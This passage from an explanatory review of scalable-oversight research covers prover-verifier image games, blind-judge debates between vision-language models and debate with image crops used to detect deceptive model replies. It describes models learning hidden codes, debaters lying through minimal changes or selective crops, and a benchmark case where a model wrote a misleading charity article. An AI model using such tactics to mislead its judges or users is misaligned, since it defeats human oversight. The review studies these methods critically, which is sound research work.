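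Two rates describe how well this works. Completeness is the share of pictures that Arthur classifies correctly from Merlin's patch. Soundness is the share on which Morgana fails to make him name a wrong class, so "don't know" counts as a success. If m is the rate at which Merlin fails and f is the rate at which Morgana fools Arthur, each taken in the class where it is higher, then completeness is 1 − m and soundness is 1 − f.

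The quantity of real interest is average precision. Take a picture y and the patch M(y) that Merlin selects from it. Find all pictures x that contain exactly the same patch in the same place, and work out what share of them belong to the same class as y. Average precision is the mean of this share over all pictures y:

average over y of P( c(x) = c(y) | x contains M(y) )

where c(x) is the true class of x. The patches of sea and sky have a precision of 50%, which is worthless with two equally common classes. At 100%, the patch settles the class. At 90%, it carries on average at least 0.53 of the one bit needed to tell the two classes apart.

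Precision can rarely be measured directly, because a patch large enough to be useful may never recur in another photograph. But m and f are easy to measure on a set of labelled pictures, and if Morgana is perfect, we can reason from them to precision. If we set aside every picture on which Arthur fails with either sender, Merlin's patches completely determine the class among the pictures that remain. Otherwise, a remaining boat picture and a remaining island picture, for example, could share the patch that Merlin sends for the boat. Arthur answers "boat" to that patch, so Morgana could fool him by sending it from the island picture, which would therefore already have been set aside.

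For imperfect players and the full set of pictures, the paper proves that

precision ≥ 1 − m − rf / (1 − m + rf/B)

Here B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller, and r is κ/α. The asymmetric feature correlation, κ, measures how unevenly Merlin's patches may be spread between the classes. The relative success rate, α, compares Morgana's skill at searching with Merlin's. The theorem assumes two classes and one correct class per image. It doesn't require training to have converged, so it applies to the three players at any point in training.

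Suppose Merlin fails on 5% of pictures, Morgana fools Arthur on 2%, and the classes are equally large. If r is 1, precision is at least 92.9%. This lower bound falls to 77.6% if r is 10, and to 43.7% if r is 50, which is too low to be useful. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the two quantities that determine r, which usually can't be measured.

### When the guarantee is weak

The paper illustrates κ with 14 pictures. In the first class, six pictures each show a different fish, and a seventh shows six different fruits. In the second class, six pictures each show a different one of those fruits, and the seventh shows all six fish. Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. Arthur is wrong only on the two pictures with six objects, so m and f are both one in seven. But each fish and each fruit appears once in each class, so the precision of every patch is 50%.

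The κ for the fish depends only on the pictures that contain at least one. Each fish appears in one of the six such pictures in the first class and in the only such picture in the second. Dividing the second share (1) by the first (1/6) gives 6. In general, κ is the largest such ratio over all sets of patches. It is large when features spread over many pictures in one class are concentrated in a few pictures in the other, because Morgana can then exploit only those few pictures.

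Researchers can't calculate κ for a realistic collection of images, but it never exceeds the number of different patches one image can contain. For rectangles of a fixed size, that is roughly the number of pixels. If Merlin may select any set of pixels, the limit grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Merlin would still have to find such a lopsided set of features, and the set would have to work on new images as well as the training images. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that finding one is computationally hard.

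The relative success rate, α, concerns pictures that contain a feature Merlin uses as evidence for a different class, such as an island picture with a patch that he uses for boats. If Morgana convinces Arthur on 45% of such island pictures, and Merlin succeeds on 90% of the boat pictures that contain such a patch, then α is 0.5. Morgana only needs to find the weaknesses in Arthur that Merlin also exploits, so a blind spot shared by Merlin and Morgana is less dangerous than in a debate. If neither of them can find a small nodule, Merlin has nothing to show Arthur, and the miss lowers completeness, which a labelled test would reveal.

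However, Morgana's search may be harder than Merlin's. In another constructed example, the pictures in one class have a few non-zero pixels whose values add up to a fixed total. Pictures in the other class contain the same pixels hidden among many others. Merlin can send all the non-zero pixels from a picture in the first class. To send the same evidence from the second class, Morgana must find the pixels that add up to the total, a problem with no known fast solution. Soundness then looks very high even though the pixels are equally common in both classes.

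This matters if a company supplies Merlin and an outside auditor supplies Morgana, as the paper proposes for checking hiring software. A weak auditor would report high soundness whether or not the company's evidence was informative. An auditor of a very capable AI would need a Morgana of similar ability, much as debate needs evenly matched debaters. The auditor would also need correct labels to measure either rate, so the audit wouldn't work for questions that nobody can answer independently.

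The guarantee also depends on the collection of pictures. In PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs, water is a strong sign of the class "boat". Merlin can send Arthur a patch of water, and Morgana cannot exploit this because the set has too few pictures of water without boats. The patch is informative about those photographs, but it would mislead Arthur about a photograph of an empty beach.

### Tests on digits and census records

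The paper's image experiments use pairs of MNIST digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9. Merlin and Morgana may each select between 1 and 64 of a picture's 784 pixels. In some runs they are neural networks, and in others search programs that work on each picture separately. The experimenters gave Morgana more weight than Merlin in Arthur's training, to favour soundness.

These patches are small enough to recur in other images, so the experimenters could compare the bound with the actual precision. The bound was always below the measured precision, which fits the assumption that κ/α is modest for these digits. It was close to the measured precision for larger selections but dropped far below it for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to stop identifying one of the two classes. One patch that Merlin selected from a 4 occurs in 13 images, all of them 4s, and one from a 2 occurs in 16,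 all of them 2s.

With five digits, the experimenters also trained Arthur and Merlin without Morgana. As they reduced the number of pixels, Arthur's error rate stayed low even though the pixels became less informative, which showed that the two had learned a code. When Morgana took part, the code disappeared and Arthur made more mistakes with small selections. He then had to rely on what the pixels showed, and a few pixels are often not enough to identify the digit.

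An experiment on census records shows the code more plainly. Arthur had to tell men from women using one entry from each person's record, and Merlin incurred a penalty for sending the entry "sex". Without pressure from Morgana, Merlin sent "education" for men and "hours per week" for women, whatever those entries contained. When the experimenters required a soundness of at least 90% and raised the penalty, accuracy fell to 45%, about the same as guessing. When they put family relationship and marital status back into the records, accuracy rose to 71%, mostly through the "relationship" entry. Morgana couldn't prevent this because that entry does contain information about sex.

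### Informative patches that people cannot read

The theorem guarantees that the patch carries information about the class, but not that a person can interpret it. Because Arthur is a neural network, Merlin may send him a scatter of pixels that occurs only in 4s but that no human would recognise as part of a 4. On a chest X-ray, the most informative patch might be a faint texture that means nothing to a radiologist. The patch may also show something that merely correlates with the disease. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers* proposes choosing verifiers whose design resembles human perception, so that provers learn to produce evidence people can read, but leaves this to future work.

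*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem by replacing pixels with named concepts. For photographs, CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, scores how well the picture matches each of 10,000 common words and two-word phrases from web captions. Merlin and Morgana each select 32 of these scores, and Arthur classifies from those. For computer-drawn scenes of simple objects, a different program, trained without labels, splits the picture into objects and describes each with a few codes. The provers then select 12 of 64 codes.

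The experimenters compared this with a pixel version of the same game and with an ordinary network that receives the whole image. Each pair of numbers in the last two columns gives completeness, then soundness.

| Pictures | Network that sees everything | Pixels selected | Pixel version | Concept version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 81.5% | 32 | 15.3% / 96.3% | 83.3% / 99.99% |
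| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 76.0% | 1,000 | 35.1% / 99.7% | 67.0% / 99.9% |
| COCOLogic (photographs sorted by logical rules) | 65.8% | 1,000 | 42.6% / 97.7% | 75.4% / 97.9% |
| CLEVR-Hans3 (drawn scenes, 3 classes) | 97.9% | 1,500 | 96.6% / 99.99% | 98.9% / 100% |
| CLEVR-Hans7 (drawn scenes, 7 classes) | 98.7% | 1,500 | 97.6% / 99.9% | 97.9% / 100% |

The pixel version fails on photographs despite its high soundness. A verifier that always answered "don't know" would have perfect soundness, so soundness means little without completeness. The comparison with the concept version is also less fair than it looks. A thousand pixels are about 2% of an ImageNet picture, while CLIP computes each concept score from the whole picture, using what it learned from a huge number of others. Selecting concepts also lowers accuracy. Before the game began, Arthur reached 77.1% on ImageNet with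 all 10,000 scores, ten points more than with the 32 that Merlin chose.

Training Arthur with Morgana mattered here as well. When Turan and colleagues left her out, completeness stayed high but soundness fell to 37.9% on CIFAR-100 and 10.4% on ImageNet. Giving her part of the training even a small weight restored soundness. Training with her gave less protection against misleading training data. In one version of the three-class scenes, irrelevant details such as the colour grey were associated with particular classes during training but not in the final test. Accuracy was 99.4% where those details still helped and 94.2% where they didn't. Adding 105 training scenes without the misleading pattern raised the second figure to 97.1%.

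Turan and colleagues do not calculate the precision bound for any of these results. CLIP's scores are continuous, so two photographs almost never share the same 32 values, which makes it impossible to estimate precision from data. They treat the theorem as motivation for the method and measure only completeness and soundness, against the particular Morgana they trained.

The selected words are often sensible. For cowboy hats, Merlin most often chose "fedora", "cowgirl", "rodeo", "southwestern" and "boots". For candles, the five most frequent choices included "advent" but also "yen". Turan and colleagues present these as hand-picked examples and acknowledge that concept quality varies across the thousand classes. They did not test whether people could use the words to catch a wrong answer.

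Replacing pixels with concepts also loses the digit game's guarantee that the evidence is genuine, because a concept score is a model's judgment about the picture. The concept extractor is frozen during training and isn't a player in the game, so if it gives a rib shadow a high score for "nodule", Merlin can pass the mistake to Arthur as evidence. Morgana can select other scores from the same list but can't dispute that one. Turan and colleagues accept that noisy or tangled concepts reduce both accuracy and intelligibility, and that their system inherits some of CLIP's biases. They also cite evidence that such concepts can differ from what experts mean by the same words, even when the final classifications are accurate. The scores selected with CLIP also contain no locations, so a person who doubts the "nodule" score has no patch of the image to inspect.

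## Judges who never see the image

A verifier that receives concept scores has to trust a model's account of what is in the picture. Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, also relied on models' accounts by using a blind judge, which receives the debaters' words but never the image. Two vision-language models (models that take images and text as input and answer in text) looked at a picture and argued about it. A language model that cannot process images then decided which of them was right.

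### A debate made of descriptions

The debaters were LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2.5-VL and two versions of Molmo, all open models with about 7 billion parameters. The judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The questions came from three standard collections. MME has yes-or-no questions about what a picture shows, MMMU has college-level questions from many subjects, and MathVista has mathematical questions about figures.

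Every model first answered every question alone. Two models debated a question only if their answers differed, and each defended its own answer. The six possible pairs disagreed on about 28% of the MME questions, 59% of the MMMU questions and 50% of the MathVista questions. If both models made the same mistake, they did not debate, so the judge could not catch it.

Each debater wrote a general description of the image. In the first round, it listed observations that supported its answer, with positions, colours and sizes, and in the second it replied to its opponent. The judge broke the arguments into premises and scored each from 1 to 3 for relevance, acceptability (whether it makes sense and fits the debater's other premises) and credibility (largely how much detail it gives). It kept the premises with full marks on all three, checked whether they fitted the same debater's description of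 the image, and chose an answer. On multiple-choice questions, it could choose an answer that neither debater had defended.

None of these steps compares a premise with the picture. Text debates usually include a similar check, in which software confirms that each quotation is genuine. Kenton and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which judges did better with verified quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Verified quotations may therefore be the most useful part of a text debate, and Adhikari and Lapata tested how well the arguments work without them.

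### Gains over weak and strong debaters

For comparison, they ran consultancies on the same questions. The consultant argued for the answer it believed, and the judge could question it over two rounds. The table gives accuracy on the disputed questions only.

| Model | Alone | Consultancy | Debate | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% | 28.6 points |
| Molmo-7B-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% | 21.0 points |
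| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% | 13.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% | 5.5 points |

The large gains in the top rows are easy to overrate, because each debate counts in the rows of both participants. A judge that always sided with Molmo-7B-O's opponents would improve on Molmo-7B-O. Qwen2.5-VL is a harder test, because a judge that always sided with it would be right in 55.0% of its debates. Debate added 5.5 points to that, only 0.6 more than consultancy did.

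Still, the judge did better than chance. Two debaters who disagree cannot both be right, so doubling their average accuracy gives the share of debates in which one of them was right. The four models average about 42%, so roughly 84% of debates had a correct side. The judge's accuracy was about 59%, which means it picked the correct side in around seven of every ten such debates, compared with the five expected from random guessing.

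Adhikari and Lapata also compared how often each model won with how often it was right. They call a model "deceptive" if it convinces the judge more often than it is right, whether or not it means to mislead. In consultancy, every model except Qwen2.5-VL met this definition. In debate, win rates rose with accuracy and roughly matched it, although LLaVA-OneVision won less often on the collections where it was more accurate. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two rates can match even when the judge is guessing. If two models are each right on half of their disputed yes-or-no questions, a judge that tosses a coin will, on average, give each of them half of the wins.

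Adhikari and Lapata then used the verdicts as training data. The judge model rewrote its reasons for each verdict as an explanation in the voice of someone looking at the picture. This resembles mirage reasoning, in which a model describes an image that nobody supplied. They trained two vision-language models to produce these explanations and tested them on a collection left out of the training. LLaVA-1.5, an older model that had not debated, rose from an average of 45.3% to 52.1% after training on debates, and fell to 43.4% after training on consultancies. LLaVA-OneVision rose from 63.2% to 67.5% with debates and to 65.0% with consultancies. They did not remove the wrong verdicts, so about four in ten of the debate explanations probably defended a wrong answer. Some of the improvement may come from imitating a larger model that reasons well. But the same model wrote the consultancy explanations,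 and there were twice as many of them, so debate itself seems to have contributed to the improvement.

### Was the judge really weaker?

Adhikari and Lapata present the experiment as a weak model supervising stronger ones. The judge was weaker only in that it could not see the images. It had more than four times as many parameters as any debater and had learned from a model specialised in reasoning. These advantages matter for questions that depend more on reasoning than on the image. For example, one MMMU question asks how many molecules of saccharin can be made from given numbers of atoms. A model that knows the formula, C₇H₅NO₃S, can work out the answer without the picture.

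Adhikari and Lapata report no control in which the judge answers alone, from only the question and the options. Its score would probably be low for questions of pure perception. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), most models fell to about 50% on a set of 300 questions when the images were missing, usually because they gave the negative answer every time. The judge's information on MME therefore probably came from the debaters, but we can't tell how much of it the judge already had on MMMU and MathVista.

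The debaters also never tried to deceive the judge. When one was wrong, it had misread the picture or reasoned badly, and careless mistakes tend to come with careless arguments, which a consistency check can catch. A model that interpreted the picture correctly but deliberately hid the truth could argue more carefully. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model with a false description could mislead the judge.

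All of these results come from a single judge model, and judges differ. In one comparison from Carro and colleagues' text debates, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop may be due to chance.

A year earlier, Kenton and colleagues had tested debate on questions about images, with a judge that could see the images. They reduced MMMU questions to two options, the right answer and a random wrong one. Of their models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process images, so it served as debater, consultant and judge. Debate was not significantly different from letting the judge answer directly (p = 0.11; chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine). They report in the main text that consultancy did significantly worse than debate, but in an appendix they exclude the image questions from that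 claim.

When one debater could choose its side, it chose the right answer to 71% of the image questions. By design, it chose the answer that the same model gave when asked directly, so the judge heard a defense of its own first answer. Because the judge and debater had the same skill and information, the experiment could not show whether debate helps a weaker judge with images.

### People who rely on descriptions

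Blind people and people with low vision judge AI descriptions of images every day, and they are closer to a human version of the blind judge than the judges in any debate experiment so far. In *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked 20 of them and 20 sighted people to rate answers to questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs. GPT-4V, Gemini and experienced human describers had written the answers. Sighted raters, who could see the photographs, marked Gemini's answers down for mistakes. Blind raters found the answers from all three sources plausible, with an average score of 0.84 out of 1.

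In interviews, the blind raters said that they trusted detailed answers more and answers that expressed uncertainty less. These preferences reward the wrong answers when a photograph is too blurred to read, because a good answer would then admit uncertainty. For photographs that earlier volunteers and workers had mostly considered unanswerable, 56% of the human describers' answers admitted some failure, compared with 14% of Gemini's. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports that model judges also favour more informative answers, and do so more strongly when they have no image. Adhikari and Lapata's credibility score also rewards detail, which a liar can easily invent.

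People may not notice how many errors they miss. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024), participants missed around half of a system's errors, yet most did not find errors hard to identify. One participant recognised a mistake only when a second, similar object appeared.

A second description can serve the same purpose as that second object. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025), Chen, Iyer and Pavel asked 15 blind or low-vision people to point out unreliable claims about nine images. Participants got one description for some images, a list of nine descriptions (three from each of three models) for others, and a summary of where nine such descriptions agreed and disagreed for the rest.

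| What participants received | False claims correctly flagged | False alarms | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 7 | 5 | 5.78 |
| List of nine | 42 | 17 | 4.76 |
| Summary of the nine | 63 | 13 | 3.93 |

Nine descriptions contain more false claims than one, which explains part of the jump from 7 to 42. The step from 42 to 63 is better evidence, because the list and the summary used the same nine descriptions. With a single description, participants mostly objected to missing details. One participant trusted a description of a chart because it sounded factual and contained no hedging, although that chart's descriptions were among the least accurate. With several descriptions, about 95% of the objections were to inconsistencies.

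However, a claim can be correct even when models are inconsistent about it. One participant flagged a correct statement about Romania on a map because some models had mentioned it and others had not. An honest debater who notices a small detail that everyone else missed could lose for the same reason. Participants also only had to say that a claim was doubtful, whereas the judge of a debate has to decide which of two conflicting claims is true.

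Outside the laboratory, blind people often have other ways to decide. *Misfitting With AI* (2024) describes how they compare apps, ask sighted people and use their other senses. One of Chen and colleagues' participants said that if two models disagreed about whether a bottle was square or round, he could settle it by holding the bottle, a kind of check that Adhikari and Lapata's judge did not have.

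### What questioning can expose

A judge with no other source of information can still catch statements that contradict each other. One of Adhikari and Lapata's debates is about a map that shades American states by their number of hospital beds. One debater first says that Georgia is darker than New Jersey, then that New Jersey is darker. The other makes the opposite switch. The judge has reason to distrust them both, but it doesn't know which state is darker.

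Another debate is about whether a picture contains fewer grey cars than small metallic minivans. One debater counts two cars and one minivan, then wrongly concludes that there are fewer cars. The judge misses this error but still rejects the argument, partly because the debater's own description of the picture mentions only clouds and sky.

Questions can also force a liar to invent details, as in the cat-or-dog game, and some may be implausible. A debater that claims a photograph shows a beach at noon has to explain any long shadows it has already mentioned. But this works only if the liar is careless or can't keep inventing plausible details.

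Suppose that the true image is I and that the liar imagines another image, I′, in which its answer would be correct. It answers every question by describing I′. Now suppose instead that I′ is the true image and that the other debater is lying by describing I. If both debaters are skilled enough to argue equally well in either role, the judge reads the same transcript in both cases and has the same chance of siding with each debater. Therefore

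P(judge is right | I is true) + P(judge is right | I′ is true) = 1

If the two images are equally common, the judge is right half the time. More rounds don't help, because they only add sentences that fit both images. The judge can do better only if it knows that one image is more likely than the other.

The best lies therefore change very little. Another of Adhikari and Lapata's questions is whether a blue umbrella is under a black one in a picture of a crowded boat. A liar can describe the boat and its passengers truthfully and swap the two umbrellas. On a chest X-ray, it can leave out only the nodule. Both descriptions of the X-ray are plausible, and a judge who falls back on what is usual will choose the clear lungs, which is right for most patients but wrong for any who have a nodule.

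This argument also makes it risky to extend Adhikari and Lapata's results to stronger models. Their judge did better than chance partly because small debaters contradict themselves. If better debaters contradict themselves less, the blind judge will lose its main source of evidence as the models it supervises improve and oversight becomes more important.

As in the cat-or-dog game, a genuine piece of the image can break the tie if it shows a place where I and I′ differ, and cross-examination helps find it. Even an imperfect judge benefits from seeing the image. When Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the pictures with blanks in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, their judges became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in 40 of 44 comparisons. Adhikari and Lapata suggest giving the judge partial access to the image, which debaters could provide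 by cropping it. A crop containing both umbrellas would probably settle the dispute about the boat, but a crop of the X-ray would help only a judge who can read it.

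## Debaters who crop, zoom and mark the image

In *Debate with Images*, Fang, Hou and colleagues (2026) let debaters support their arguments by boxing, enlarging or outlining parts of a picture. The judge also sees the whole picture, so it is not blind. It also answers a different question, which is whether a vision-language model's earlier reply to a user about the image was deceptive.

### A reply that contradicts what the model saw

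Fang and colleagues call a reply deceptive if it misrepresents how the model interpreted the image, judging by the reasoning the model wrote before replying. For example, a model deceives a user who is hoping for a horse if it identifies a deer in its reasoning but tells the user the animal is a horse. If the model had mistaken the deer for a horse, the same reply would only be an error.

Their benchmark, MM-DeceptionBench, has 1,013 cases with 1,096 images, more than 95% of them real. Each case describes a situation, a user and a request that put some pressure on the model to mislead. In one, a planner wants text to promote a beach, and the model could mislead readers by leaving out the pollution shown in the photograph. Other cases create pressure to invent details, flatter the user, obscure the answer with jargon, or exaggerate or understate the model's own abilities.

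Nine annotators wrote the cases and tried them on ten models. If a model refused or stayed honest, the annotators raised the pressure and tried again, so the benchmark can't show how often models deceive people in ordinary use. The annotators' instructions also contradict each other. According to one passage, annotators must reject a case if the deception stops when a caption replaces the image. According to another, deception that continues with a caption is a sign that the image matters too little. The second rule fits the purpose of the benchmark, so the first is probably a mistake.

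The judge reads both the model's reasoning and its reply. Models that do not normally reason in writing were prompted to write "secret reasoning and strategy" before the reply, and this wording may itself encourage scheming.

### How the debate works

One debater must argue that the reply was deceptive and the other that it was not. Each statement pairs an argument with a list of operations on the image. To draw a box, for example, a debater gives a position, a width and a height as fractions of the picture, plus a short label. The rules require an operation for every claim about the image. A program applies the operations to the original image and adds the results to the transcript, where the opponent and the judge can see them. If x is the image, e an operation and f the program, then the evidence is

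v = f(x, e)

so a debater chooses e but never supplies v directly.

After the last round, the judge reviews the case and the whole debate and gives a verdict. In the formal version of the game, a debater scores +1 for winning and −1 for losing, minus a small penalty for each operation. The debaters are ordinary models prompted to persuade the judge with as few operations as possible, and were not trained on this score.

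Some of the available operations deserve more trust than others. Zooming copies pixels from the original. A box adds only a position and the debater's own label. Segmentation outlines an object, and depth estimation shows how far away each part of the scene seems, but both rely on software that can misinterpret the image. To save money, Fang and colleagues used only boxes, points and lines in their large experiments.

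In a worked example from *Debate with Images*, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote an article for a children's charity about a photograph of a boy in a field. The article said that he was gathering wild herbs and had callused hands. A single judge found nothing deceptive, and neither did the judge of a text-only debate. In the debate with images, the accuser drew boxes around the wheat surrounding the boy, the uprooted plants and the soil on their roots, and argued that the boy was weeding. That debate's judge ruled the article deceptive with 90% confidence.

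The boxes are evidence that the article doesn't fit the photograph, but the definition also requires that the model knew this. Fang and colleagues point out that the model's reasoning mentioned plants and a rural setting. A model could identify both and still mistake weeds for herbs. The callused hands are a clearer case, because they are not visible in the photograph.

### Results on the benchmark

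Fang and colleagues tested the method on 582 of the cases. The table shows the judge's accuracy against the annotators' labels, followed by Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would give.

| Model | Direct judgment | Majority of three votes | Text-only debate | Debate with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.5% / 0.30 | 59.0% / 0.27 | 73.5% / 0.43 | 76.0% / 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% / 0.48 | 80.0% / 0.52 | 79.9% / 0.46 | 82.2% / 0.52 |
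| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.1% / 0.41 | 77.5% / 0.45 | 74.5% / 0.42 | 80.0% / 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.6% / 0.35 | 69.2% / 0.40 | 72.0% / 0.43 | 77.3% / 0.49 |

GPT-4o improved by 14.5 points, of which 12 came from debating in words and 2.5 from the image operations. The image operations added more for Claude Sonnet 4 (5.5 points) and Qwen (5.3). For Claude, text-only debate was slightly worse than no debate. For Gemini, debate with images had the same kappa as a majority vote but cost more. In a cost comparison using Qwen, debate with images cost 5.5 times as much as direct judgment, and majority voting cost 3 times as much.

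The published error rates imply that annotators had labelled about 71% of the replies deceptive, so a judge that always said "deceptive" would be right 71% of the time, with a kappa of zero. GPT-4o's direct judgments were less accurate than that because it caught only half of the deceptive replies, though it wrongly flagged just 10% of the honest ones. Its scores with images and debate imply that it caught roughly three quarters of the deceptive replies but wrongly flagged about a quarter of the honest ones. Some of its large gain in accuracy therefore came from flagging more replies on a benchmark where most are deceptive. The rise in kappa from 0.30 to 0.46 is stronger evidence that it also got better at telling deceptive replies from honest ones.

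The visual operations helped less on other tasks. Fang and colleagues also used questions that nobody can answer without seeing the picture, and the operations added 0.5 to 2.2 points over text-only debate. On a test of safety judgments, where the pictures matter less, two of the four models did better without the operations.

The labels are also uncertain. Outside raters who received no contextual cues agreed with them on 85% of cases, with a kappa of 0.66. Gemini's 82.2% is close to that figure, and a judge that scores above 85% may be learning the annotators' habits rather than getting better at recognising deception. The annotators who labelled the replies had helped write the cases, so they knew what kind of deception each was meant to produce. But the outside raters may have disagreed with some labels only because they lacked the context.

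Each result appears under a single model's name, which suggests that one model played both debaters and the judge. If so, the experiment tests whether arguing over marked images makes a model a better judge of deception, but not whether such arguments let a weaker judge supervise a stronger model.

### Which tools help, and how many debaters

Zoom was the best single tool. With two debaters and two rounds, Qwen reached 73.3% with zoom alone, 71.2% with boxes, points and lines, and just under 70% with either depth estimation or segmentation. With every tool available, it fell to 68.4%. GPT-4o dropped only slightly, from 77.2% with zoom alone to 76.9% with the full set. Fang and colleagues think that unnecessary tools distract weaker models.

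They also fixed the number of markings each Qwen debater made. The judge was right 71.0% of the time with no markings, and between 71.8% and 73.9% of the time with one to seven. With the rest of the debate held constant, the benefit from marking seems smaller than the 5.3 points in the main results.

Two debaters improved from 70.7% after one round to 77.3% after three, then levelled off. Larger teams often did better, up to 82.3% with five debaters and three rounds, but six did worse than five at every number of rounds. The transcripts may have been too long for the model to handle well.

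The size of each side influenced the verdict, although the judge was instructed to ignore it. The judge caught 82.5% of the deceptive replies with two accusers and one defender, but only 57.2% with one accuser and two defenders. The accuracies reported for teams of three and five match those of teams with an extra accuser, and an extra accuser helps when 71% of the replies are deceptive. But evenly split teams of four reached 79.0% after two rounds, compared with 73.2% for two debaters, so an extra accuser can't explain the whole benefit of larger teams.

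### The same tools on ordinary questions

In *DREAM*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) reran the method with smaller models on six sets of questions about images. In their text debate, the models exchange answers and revise them.

| Model | Direct answer | Text debate | Debate with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 33.5% | 43.9% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.2% | 47.0% | 41.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 49.7% | 48.9% | 46.4% |

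Debate with images came last for all three models. Nguyen and colleagues blame the fixed resolution at which models process their crops, but they were promoting a rival method that chooses the resolution for each question. Small models may also be bad at choosing where to point. Debate about images is unreliable more generally, and *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), which supplied the six collections, warns that agents can reinforce each other's mistakes.

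Models can agree on an answer while relying on different evidence, and having them draw boxes around that evidence can reveal this. In *Seeing Before Agreeing*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked three models to answer 300 questions and box the evidence for their answers. When all three gave the same answer, they were right 86.0% of the time if their boxes matched and 77.7% of the time if the boxes didn't match. These groups contained only 107 and 85 questions, so the gap could be due to chance.

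The full system, which let models revise their answers after seeing each other's boxes, gives firmer evidence. Removing the boxes lowered its average accuracy on four benchmarks from 80.7% to 77.5%. In one example, a model that had mistaken a white chair for a backpack corrected its answer after seeing the others' boxes. But these models were cooperating, and none had an incentive to box something misleading.

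Matching boxes also don't guarantee that the models perceived the region correctly. Liang, Wei and Zheng (2026), in *Multi-Agent Undercover Gaming*, test perception by altering the picture and checking which models notice. Because the experimenters know what they changed, they can identify a model that is making things up without knowing the answer to the original question.

When debaters disagree, *DART* (Sivakumaran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the disagreement to choose a specialised program, such as an object detector or a text reader, that can add new information. This scored 68.9% on a set of everyday questions, compared with 65.5% for debate with a judge. On three-dimensional medical scans, ordinary debate scored 2.7 points below the best single model, while DART, with a medical model among its tools, scored slightly above that single model. However, debaters are prompted to assume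 that a tool is right when it contradicts them, so a mistaken tool could override a debater who saw the image correctly.

### The information-decay argument

Fang and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for using images. Let I(x; D) be the mutual information between the image x and the debate D, meaning how much the debate reveals about the image. They assume that only a fraction γ of this information survives each round. If γ is 0.8, a text debate keeps 64% of its original information after three rounds. New visual evidence replaces some of what was lost, which gives

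I(x; Dₙ) ≥ I(x; Dₙ text) + Σ γⁿ⁻ᵏ I(x; Eₖ | Dₖ₋₁)

where the sum runs from round 2 to round n and Eₖ is the set of operations in round k. Each term counts what those operations reveal beyond the earlier rounds, reduced by the decay since then.

The problem is the assumption of decay, which treats a text debate as a chain in which each statement depends on the image only through the previous statement. That may describe debaters who saw the image once and then put it away. But a judge who reads the whole transcript still has the first statement after the third, so adding statements can't reduce the information in the transcript. Fang and colleagues also define the judge's record to include the image, so the record contains all the image's information with or without boxes. A box can still help by directing the judge's attention, but the proposition doesn't measure attention or whether the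 judge reaches the right verdict.

They also claim that a deceptive debater needs more visual evidence than an honest one, because it has to avoid regions of the image that contradict it and keep its made-up claims consistent. They give reasons for this but no proof, and a single well-chosen crop may be enough to mislead.

### Who cuts the crop

Every method in which a debater points to evidence assumes that the judge sees genuine pixels. Irving and colleagues compare debate without that guarantee to arguing about whether a coin landed heads or tails when nobody reveals the coin. If debaters could send the judge their own pictures, a capable one could add a nodule to a lung scan or remove one. Debaters should therefore supply only coordinates and have a trusted program crop the image, as in *Debate with Images*.

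The program also has to enlarge the crop without adding anything. Ordinary enlargement makes a blurred edge bigger, but software that sharpens the edge with a generative model may add detail that the scanner never recorded. Labels need separate treatment, because the pixels in a box marked "nodule" are genuine even though the word is disputed.

A perfectly genuine crop can still mislead by leaving out its surroundings. In the earlier example of the lay judge, a crop around the round shadow on the right lung leaves out the matching shadow on the left, which would suggest a nipple. A crop of clean sand could make a polluted beach look spotless. Consultancy has no remedy for this unless the judge thinks to ask for more of the picture. In a debate, the opponent can widen the crop. Alice's evidence x then has to meet a stricter test:

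∃x ∀y ⊇ x H(q, x, y)

which reads: there is a crop x such that, for every wider view y containing it, the judge still accepts the claim.

Widening the view loses detail when the judge can see only a limited number of pixels. If the view becomes twice as wide and twice as high but the window stays the same size, a nodule 20 pixels across shrinks to 10. The experiments on the smallest recognisable images showed that even a slight reduction can make an object unrecognisable. Bob should therefore show the wide view next to Alice's crop, with the crop's position marked on the wide view, so that the judge can see both the detail and its surroundings.

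Sometimes the missing context lies outside the picture. Fang and colleagues illustrate their method with a kitchen that looks spacious because of a wide-angle lens. A wider crop can't correct that impression, so a debater has to estimate distances or explain what the lens does. On a chest X-ray, the decisive context may be last year's scan. Fang and colleagues' results don't show how well opponents counter selective crops, because the judge could always look at the whole image.

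### When the whole image is a forgery

A trusted cropping program will copy a forged scan as faithfully as a real one. If the scan was forged before the debate, both debaters will argue about the same false evidence. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* distinguishes this danger from the danger that a model misreads a genuine scan. An honest debater could point to signs of forgery, but recent experiments suggest that even specialists find them hard to recognise.

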